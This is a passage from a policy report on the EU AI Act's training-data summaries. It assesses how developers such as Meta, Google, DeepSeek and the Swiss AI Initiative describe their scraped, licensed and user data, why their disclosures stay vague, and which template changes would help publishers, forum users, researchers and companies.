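The last two rows show that these numbers don't measure difficulty. A company that rents or owns thousands of processors knows how long it used them, yet only two of the 41 releases met the criterion in each row. Some developers published partial figures, such as total processor hours, and got no credit for them.

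Overlap with test questions has the lowest score, partly because a developer has to report the overlap for every test of the model's abilities to get credit. For Llama 3.1, Meta searched for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both the training data and the tests. It published results for important tests but not for every test, so it scored zero.

Language shares should be easier to report. Llama 2 met this criterion, and Meta could have met it again for Llama 3.1 by counting the results of its language detector. Accurate shares are harder to produce because detectors make mistakes, especially with small languages.

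The categories also overlap. The guidance for the criterion on kinds of content suggests sorting web pages by address into groups such as news, social media and online shops. In a model trained mainly on web text, the shares of languages and subjects mostly describe that text. Low scores on these criteria therefore support the view that developers describe web data badly.

User data looks much better documented in the audit, almost entirely because the developers of fully open models had none to report. Among open-weight models, licensed data is about as badly documented as user data. A developer can earn a separate point on payments for licensed data just by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure, but only one open-weight release earned it.

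The audit has no separate criterion for synthetic data. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found unclear wording about it in the EU summaries, even though the template has fields for it. A developer that generates text knows which model wrote it and what instructions the model received. The K2 Team, for example, devotes far more of its report to synthetic text than to web text. The exception is synthetic text that somebody else put online, like the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web pages. Nobody can count that text exactly, which makes web data harder to describe.

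The grades for the EU summaries aren't enough to rank the categories either, because most of the open developers with full marks reported no crawling and no user data. Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 have scores for actual descriptions in all three main sections, but on transparency Google scored higher for scraped data than for user data, while Mistral scored higher for user data. Google's worst section was public datasets. The template also requires so little about user data that a provider can get a decent score for a description with very little detail.

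### Lost records and the cost of compiling them

Some developers may no longer have the information. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that teams build datasets through improvised, repeated decisions and later describe these as a tidy sequence of steps. Even Ai2, which documents its work better than most, gives contradictory accounts of how it removed repeated passages from Dolma 3. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* lists incomplete and unreliable metadata among the obstacles to building openly licensed collections.

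Orr is mainly interested in the reasons behind the decisions. Outsiders don't know how the large companies' crawlers find new pages or which ones they fetch first, and a list of sites wouldn't explain this. If a team never wrote down why it chose a filter's threshold, others could reproduce the filtering by rerunning the code but still wouldn't know the reason for the threshold.

Lost records don't explain most of the gaps in the EU summaries. A crawler needs a page's address to fetch it, and a company is unlikely to forget its crawler's name or the months it ran. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows for missing information only for models released before August 2025.

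The work of compiling and reviewing documentation better explains some of the missing detail. A large provider may have text, images and video from many teams, and its lawyers will want to check anything it publishes. But the domain list takes little computing. A program reduces each page's address to its domain and adds the size of the page's text to that domain's total, then sorts the totals and keeps the top 10%.

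Dolma has pages from 45 million domains. At about 50 bytes per domain, the names and totals would take less than 2.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. A company with a bigger crawl would have to read more pages, but it already reads all of them when it filters the text. Compiling the totals becomes difficult only if the company separated the text from the addresses and kept no link between them.

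### What small teams have shown

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies should be able to publish good summaries, since small teams of researchers and open-source developers have done so without being overburdened.

The evidence for this claim looked strong when it was written in March, before the large companies had published any summaries. Those companies have since published many, but small developers' summaries are still better. In December, the AI Accountability Lab gave ten summaries at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness. They came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn.

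The small teams largely avoided the two hard sections, which weakens this argument. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares the answers of seven providers. OpenAI and Meta answered "yes" on user data, while the providers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 answered "no". The paper also lists all three as having done no crawling of their own. That is wrong for Bielik, but the other two teams did rely on public datasets.

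These teams have therefore shown that a small organisation can fill in the form, but not that it can describe hundreds of billions of crawled pages or several years of chats. SpeakLeash did have a crawl to describe and, like the large companies, left out the domain list. This omission is weak evidence that a crawl is hard to describe, because SpeakLeash had the domain names.

A company that runs its own crawler is in some ways better placed than the small teams to describe its web data. It has the addresses of the pages it fetched, so it can rank the domains with a single count. A team using somebody else's dataset has only the details that the compilers kept. The company may well have more text to count, but it also has more computers and staff.

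The section on public datasets allows a fairer comparison, because every provider in Maynard's collection reported using some. The first Apertus summary and both Pleias summaries got full marks for transparency in this section, while those from NVIDIA, Mistral and Google did much worse. Large companies may combine more datasets than small teams, but the template requires names and links only for the largest datasets. Copying a name and a link takes minutes, so the difficulty of the task is a poor explanation for Google's low score.

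No such comparison exists for user data, since most of the small teams with high scores had no user data. Mistral has shown that the first step is easy. Open Future quotes Mistral's technical documentation for Large 3, which states that the training data included "user generated input and output from Mistral AI products such as Le Chat". This connects a named product to a specific open-weight model, although "such as" means the list of products may be incomplete.

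### Trade secrets

Companies often say that vague descriptions protect trade secrets. In June 2024, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* quoted a defender of this view who compared building models to cooking, with "a secret part of the recipe that the best chefs wouldn't share". The argument has some merit, since a competitor that could copy Ai2's mixture of topics could skip the experiments behind it.

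Open Future (2024) replied that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket justification when people have legitimate reasons to want the information. In December 2025, it argued that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets because all the major companies pretrain on roughly the same material, which is everything publicly available that they can get. It expects their lists of top domains to be nearly identical and suspects that the companies are reluctant to admit this.

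Open Future couldn't compare the lists, because the companies had not published any. Its claim may also be too strong for filtered data, since developers filter the same archive very differently. But the filters, the proportions and the number of repetitions are the parts of the process most like a recipe, and a domain list contains none of them. If the lists turned out to be nearly identical, they would tell researchers little about how two models differ, but a publisher could still check whether its own site was included.

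Secrecy is an even weaker reason for leaving out a crawler's name. Crawlers normally identify themselves to every site they visit, so site operators already have the names in their logs. But the operators have no statement that the company used what the crawler collected to train a particular model.

### Fear of lawsuits

Such a statement could help somebody sue the developer. Orr argues that copyright litigation has given developers a reason to be opaque, and cites *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors that ended in a settlement. Public-interest developers have the same fear as large companies, since *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* includes them in the trend it describes towards sharing less.

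A recent EU case shows how a lack of information can help a developer. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about training Gemini on the articles and about using them in the chatbot's answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which advises the Court of Justice but doesn't bind it, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. He considered the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible, because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users.

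If Google had published a domain list that included the publisher's site, the assumption would have had some support. The case doesn't show that this is why Google didn't publish one, and Szpunar also objected that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication. But other providers could still conclude from the opinion that publishing such a list might help a publisher's claim against them.

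Suppose a provider lists 100,000 scraped domains, and one belongs to a newspaper that had opted out. The list gives the newspaper evidence that it could hardly have obtained by questioning the model. If the provider leaves out the list, the newspaper has to find other evidence, and the provider risks a fine that the AI Office may never impose. Publishing an incomplete list is also fairly safe for the provider because, as Shen and colleagues explain, verifying that a developer has reported all its training data is very difficult without knowing which texts to test for.

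Honest disclosure can therefore be riskier than silence, at least while regulators rarely punish silence. The incentive to be vague is strongest for a provider that ignored opt-outs. But defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner, so a provider that believes it acted lawfully also has a reason to be vague, and a vague summary isn't evidence that the provider broke the law.

Providers' omissions fit this explanation. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. It also found that none of the summaries it examined in August mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. But the same summaries leave out sites that nobody has sued over, so providers may also be reluctant to give details in general.

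Data protection law creates a similar incentive. A developer that published a precise estimate of the health details left in its data would give regulators a reason to investigate.

Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative face some of the same legal risks and still name their sources. However, they may be less attractive to sue because they have less money, and research organisations have more freedom under EU copyright law, so their disclosure doesn't show that the risk is small for a company like Meta.

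### Unclear instructions and late enforcement

The European Commission's vague wording caused some of the confusion about how to rank domains, and Bertuzzi warned in August 2025 that it could encourage companies to limit what they disclose. A cautious provider might prefer a general description to a list that the AI Office could later reject.

But a provider could choose a reasonable measure and state which one it used. Many providers also leave out the crawler's name, the dates of the crawl and the version of Common Crawl, which the uncertainty doesn't affect. The vagueness also predates the template, since Meta's description of Llama 2's data was just as vague two years earlier.

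Open Future's other explanation is that companies were stalling. Until enforcement began, each could wait for a competitor to publish the first complete summary. Blankvoort and colleagues similarly suspected companies of using the delay to disclose as little as possible.

Maynard's more charitable explanation is that most of the missing summaries were for models released before the duty began and so weren't due until August 2027. This doesn't apply to several prominent models. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, Google released Gemini 3 that November, and Mistral released its 3-series models in early December. As of December 9, 2025, Open Future had found no meaningful summary for any of them.

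Events since August 2026 support the view that enforcement matters. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The same week, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that EU officials had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. The Commission had also contacted developers that hadn't published a summary.

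In early August, the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The data is unlikely to have become much easier to describe in those four months, though this doesn't prove that the requests prompted the new summaries. However, none of the three companies got more than a C+ for transparency. So far, enforcement seems to have had more effect on whether companies publish a summary than on how much they put in it.

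The companies have explained little in public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Companies made some of their clearest statements while resisting disclosure, as in xAI's lawsuit in California and Google's warning to the FMTI that detailed reports could help attackers. Because these companies have an interest in making their reasons sound responsible, the pattern of what they omit is better evidence than what they say. Domain lists, crawler names and snapshot dates cost little to provide and are useful to anyone considering a legal claim. Weak enforcement and fear of lawsuits explain their absence better than lost records or cost do.

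### Two different difficulties

More work would improve descriptions of scraped data but never complete them, because the data is so varied and nobody recorded much of what people want to know. A developer with every page address still can't say who wrote each page, under what licence, or whether the text first appeared somewhere else. No short description can cover millions of sites, from government portals to gardening forums. A domain list would help a forum's operator check whether the site was included, but someone who posted there about his bad back would need a way to search for his own comment.

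A company knows far more about its user data than about its scraped web data, because its systems normally record which account sent each message, when, and through which product. But the messages are sensitive, so the company can't publish even a small sample without risking somebody's privacy. It could safely publish large totals by product and year, but few rules or scoring schemes require even that. Slaughter and May notes that the Commission encourages providers to go beyond the template's minimum in places. A company that does so for user data reveals more about its practices than its competitors have to, and gets little in return.

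## Who can use the summaries, and what would make them more useful?

A company choosing a model can learn a lot from a well-written summary, but a publisher, forum user or researcher usually wants to know whether one particular text is in the training data. They can't find this out from the EU template, even if the provider fills in every field correctly.

### From descriptions to the data itself

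Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of transparency. Outsiders get a description of the data at the first two levels and some form of access to it at the other three.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Facts about the content and how the developer processed it | Apertus 1.5 has about 17 trillion tokens of text |
| 1b. Supply chain information | Facts about who collected the data, when and on what terms | SpeakLeash ran its crawler from November 2022 to May 2025 |
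| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to whether a given document is in the data | A service that checks one web page |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or instructions for generating it | The public datasets within a larger mixture |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for at least one part of training | Ai2's Dolma 3 mixture |

A level 2a service lets people check whether a particular item is in the data. People with full access can check this themselves, but they still need supply chain information, because the text doesn't show whether anyone agreed to its use or was paid for it.

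Shen and colleagues then list fourteen purposes that data transparency could serve and identify the least that developers would have to disclose for each. Descriptions are enough for ten, such as learning how a developer cleaned its data or whether it had licences. Checking whether one's own name is in the data, protecting a copyrighted work and checking for test questions each require a lookup. Judging whether the data is representative requires a large sample or the whole dataset. The researchers matched purposes to disclosures using their own judgement and did not test the results on users. They found no policy that requires lookups for people who want to check for their own information.

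The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for Apertus 1.5 some of its highest grades and the summary for DeepSeek-V4 some of its lowest. Ai2 goes further than either developer by letting anyone search the training data of its OLMo models. Infini-gram, a search engine from researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, counts how often a phrase occurs in a corpus. OlmoTrace takes an answer that a model has just written and shows training documents that contain passages from it word for word.

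### A news publisher

A newspaper that wants payment for its articles first needs to find out whether a developer used them. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute names its large web datasets, so the newspaper can look for its domain in any of them that include page addresses. For opt-outs, the institute reused its January 2025 list of sites that blocked AI crawlers, although the new pretraining data runs to April 2026. A newspaper that first blocked these crawlers in the summer of 2025 can infer that it isn't on the list and that its older articles may still be in the data.

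In the model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) divides its pretraining data into public information from the internet and datasets licensed from third parties. The newspaper's articles could have come from either source, since a database company with the right to resell them could have licensed them to DeepSeek. DeepSeek names no websites or licensors in the card, and the AI Accountability Lab gave DeepSeek's EU summary no credit for scraped data.

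The newspaper could use infini-gram to search the OLMo data for a distinctive sentence from one of its articles. A match would show that the sentence is in the data, though the developer may have taken it from another site that reprinted the article.

The newspaper would learn less from a perfectly completed template than from this search. If the provider ran its own crawler, the domain list would probably include a big newspaper, but it wouldn't show which articles the provider took or when. If the provider used Common Crawl, it wouldn't have to give a domain list. The newspaper also can't ask the AI Office to settle the matter. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that copyright disputes stay with national courts, where rights holders have to prove that a developer used their content.

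### The man on the gardening forum

The man with the bad back wants to know about two texts, his forum comment and his message to a chatbot. The Swiss institute's summary helps with the message, because the institute answered "no" to both questions about user data. For the comment, he would have to search several very large web datasets, which few forum users could do. He can at least work out that if his comment was in the data, his village, employer and operations stayed in it, because the institute used the same filter for personal information as in the first version.

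DeepSeek writes that it excludes sensitive information from its pretraining data but that some personal information may remain incidentally. For later training, it says its research team produced pairs of questions and answers, with "a small portion potentially based on user input", which it says it anonymizes. This is hard to reconcile with the full marks that DeepSeek's EU summary got for user data, which normally go to summaries that answer "no" when asked whether user data was used. DeepSeek may have meant only that it reserves the right to use such input. Users of its chatbot can't tell from these documents whether V4 was trained on users' messages.

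Infini-gram would let the man search the OLMo data for a phrase from his comment, while OlmoTrace would help only if a model repeated his words. If he found nothing, the comment might still be in the data, since a filter may have masked part of the phrase. His employer could use the same search to find the comment. A service that accepted only long passages and answered only yes or no would reduce this risk, because people would need to have most of the comment already.

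The best possible EU summary would give him the forum's domain, if the forum was large enough, and the name of the chatbot. It wouldn't cover his comment, his message or the period when the company collected chats.

### A researcher checking for test questions

The template has no field for test questions in the training data, although a provider could mention them under optional information about data processing. The Swiss institute used that space to explain how it limits memorization. During training, it left out about one token in fifty when scoring the model's predictions, so the model wouldn't learn long passages word for word. This protects authors, but it probably makes it harder for outsiders to show from its output that the model was trained on a particular text.

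The researcher can search the pretraining datasets that the institute names. Post-training data matters at least as much, because its requests and replies can closely resemble test questions. As of July 2026, the institute had published its code for preparing this data for the first version, but not yet for version 1.5.

Researchers would want to search DeepSeek's question-and-answer pairs. The company says it made them manually or automatically, but its model card doesn't mention checking them against tests.

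With the OLMo data, the researcher can search for each question directly, but an exact search would miss reworded or translated questions. The researcher could instead test whether the model can recite a question, but this would be evidence, not proof, that the question was in the data. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word even though the passages were not in their training data.

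### A company choosing a model

Suppose a company wants a model to help draft legal letters in Slovenian. It can learn from the Apertus 1.5 summary that the text covers more than 1,000 languages, roughly in proportion to how common each is on the web, and that the institute added legal datasets. The summary doesn't give the amount of Slovenian text. A medical company would need to read the same summary more carefully, because the institute says it emphasized medical content, but the medical dataset it names consists of annotated images.

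Because the institute names its datasets, the company's lawyers can also check its claims. The institute says it excluded data under share-alike licences, which require people to release adapted versions under the same terms. But it gives the licence of a speech dataset as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", where "SA" stands for share-alike. It may have used only the CC-BY part of that dataset, and the lawyers could ask whether it did.

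DeepSeek's model card is useful to a company that wants to install and use V4. The company can learn that the weights have a permissive licence and how much text the model can process at once. About the training data, the company mostly gets assurances that DeepSeek complies with the law.

Even a complete template wouldn't give the share of each language or subject. The company could measure these shares itself from the OLMo data. But Shen and colleagues point out that representative data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model, and that a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training. The company would have to test the model on its own letters no matter what the developer disclosed, so it loses less from a vague summary than the other three do.

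### What a summary can do without a lookup

Under Recital 107, a summary should help people enforce their rights, so it is fair to judge it by whether people can look things up in it. The summary is also meant to be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and the European Commission decided against listing individual works. CSPLA (2024), a French government advisory body on copyright, argued that the Act doesn't rule out a list of the protected content used for training. Either way, the need for brevity doesn't justify a provider leaving out its crawler's name.

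Summaries can also be useful to people who never read them. Open Future argues that the summaries would improve public understanding of how companies build these models, even if individuals can't use them to enforce their rights. If all the big companies turned out to use nearly the same web data, policymakers might put less effort into tracing individual works and more into sharing the proceeds. Shen and colleagues suggest designing disclosure for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret it for everyone else.

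These groups can take their findings to regulators. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. A newspaper could use the complaint tool to report a missing domain list. But the AI Act doesn't explicitly give individuals the right to sue over a poor summary, so the newspaper depends on the AI Office to act.

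Something close to this happened in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab published its criticism of 39 summaries on August 7, and Euractiv reported on it with comments from providers and the AI Office. The AI Office sent its first formal requests 17 days after the lab's publication, but the lab's work may not have prompted them, since the Commission had already made informal enquiries. The lab also relied on gaps in the summaries rather than the information in them. The lawsuits by Reddit against Anthropic and by Like Company against Google aren't evidence that summaries work, because both began before either AI company had published one.

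### Enforcement since August 2026

In its first requests, according to Euractiv, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies, but said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

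A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, whatever it finds about the company's models, and the rules apply to companies based outside the EU.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Accountability Lab's tracker alone has more than 120 entries for published and missing summaries, and the staff must also consider safety.

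Shen and colleagues use American food labels to show what can happen when regulators rarely check disclosures. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped this kind of sampling. The AI Office could sample summaries in a similar way, since it can demand documents. Each year it could ask a few providers for their full domain counts and compare these with what they published. This could reveal false answers that the Office would miss if it only checked that providers had filled in the form.

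### Which repairs would help?

In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suggest several changes to the summaries and the template, and other groups have suggested more. The table shows what each change would offer the four readers.

| Proposed change | Publisher | Forum user | Researcher | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Common Crawl snapshots | Whether its pages could be in the data | Whether his thread could be | Which tests are too new to be in them | Age of the web text |
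| Full domain lists | Whether its site is in the data | Whether the forum is | Little | Sites it wants to avoid |
| Answers on request | An answer about its site | An answer about the forum | Nothing | Little |
| Central EU portal | Easier access | Easier access | Easier access | Easier comparison |
| Links to privacy notices | Nothing | His rights over his chats | Nothing | Help with privacy checks |
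| Record of reused data | Whether earlier scraping still matters | The same | Which earlier audits still apply | Inherited legal risks |
| Open Future and Mozilla's blueprint | Weight of each big site | Little | Exact sizes and filtering steps | Better overview of the data |
| Membership lookup | An answer about an article | An answer about his comment | An answer about a question | Little |

Naming the exact Common Crawl snapshots would probably help most for the least work. A provider would need to add only a few lines, and anyone could then look up a page in Common Crawl's index. If the page isn't in any of the named snapshots, the provider didn't get it from Common Crawl, but the provider's filters may still have removed a page that is there. The snapshot dates would also give researchers a cutoff, because a test that first appeared in June can't be in a snapshot from April, although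 some of its questions may come from older sources.

Full domain lists would be more informative, but only if they also covered filtered copies of Common Crawl, because many developers of open models would otherwise have nothing to list. Small sites would benefit most, since the current rule covers only what Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, calls the most relevant domains. A provider could publish the list as a separate file next to the model's weights.

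The Commission already encourages providers to answer questions about unlisted domains. This takes providers little effort, but each site owner has to write to every provider, and none of them has to reply. The owner also can't check the answer. If providers have to count their domains anyway to answer such questions, they might as well publish the results.

A portal would make the summaries easier to find. The European Commission requires providers to publish each summary on their websites and wherever they distribute the model, but the AI Accountability Lab found some only by accident. Blankvoort and colleagues propose that the portal include an online form to guide providers. Such a form could reject a "yes" to the question about crawlers until the provider had entered a crawler's name and dates, which would have caught the empty section in the July summary for Apertus 1.5.

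The forum user would benefit most if the section on user data linked to a privacy notice. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that providers could state their purpose and legal basis in that section, or link to a page that does. Companies change their privacy notices, so the link should lead to the version in force when the company collected the chats. The current version may describe choices that users didn't have then.

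The template already has a field for the model that a new one is based on, but this field doesn't cover reused data. In its model card, DeepSeek enters "N/A" for V4's dependencies, even though it built V4's pretraining data on V3's. The entry is probably correct, since V4 isn't a modified version of V3, but readers can't learn from it that the older data is still in use. The Swiss institute handles this better by listing six datasets that both versions of Apertus use and explaining that it processed them in the same way. Providers could add a similar list to every summary and keep old versions online, as Blankvoort and colleagues recommend.

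Open Future and Mozilla's blueprint asks for much more than the template, including exact dataset sizes, more about licensed data, and technical details of filtering, anonymization and annotation. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, by a contributor to the blueprint, calls it one of the most comprehensive proposals of its time. The blueprint's domain list would show how much each site contributed, but for a crawl of a million text sites, its 5% rule would name half as many sites as the template does. The blueprint is therefore better for people who study the data as a whole than for the owner of a small forum.

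A lookup is the only proposal in the table that would directly answer the questions of the publisher, the forum user and the researcher, but it is the hardest to build. Shen and colleagues warn that it would be costly and might reveal how a company prepares its data. The developer would also have to decide what counts as a match. If the lookup searched only for identical text, it could return "no" for an article that the developer had paraphrased for training.

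Outsiders would also need a way to check the answers. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset before training, so that it couldn't later swap the dataset undetected. It would still have to prove that it trained on that dataset and nothing else, and the methods for this are not yet practical for large models.

Publishers can test whether a model trained on their pages by planting "canaries", made-up strings that appear nowhere else. If a model later completes one, it almost certainly trained on that page or a copy. But a filter may remove the string, and a string that appears only once among trillions of tokens is unlikely to be memorized. Courts can order much more disclosure. Shen and colleagues cite an American case in which a judge let data owners inspect OpenAI's training data, but a lawsuit is expensive for a newspaper that only wants to know whether its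 articles were used.

It is unclear when any of these changes might reach the template. The AI Accountability Lab writes that the template is meant to change over time but gives no date. The Commission has also consulted the public on copyright and AI, with a deadline of November 3, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). That consultation covered copyright much more broadly, so it may not lead to a new template.

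Before the Commission adopted the current template, it received more than 430 responses to its first consultation and comments from 111 organisations and other interested parties. People commenting on a form may miss problems that they would find by using it. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend workshops in which the intended readers test each field. The AI Office could give a publisher and a forum user a completed summary, ask them to find out whether the provider used their work, and see where they get stuck.
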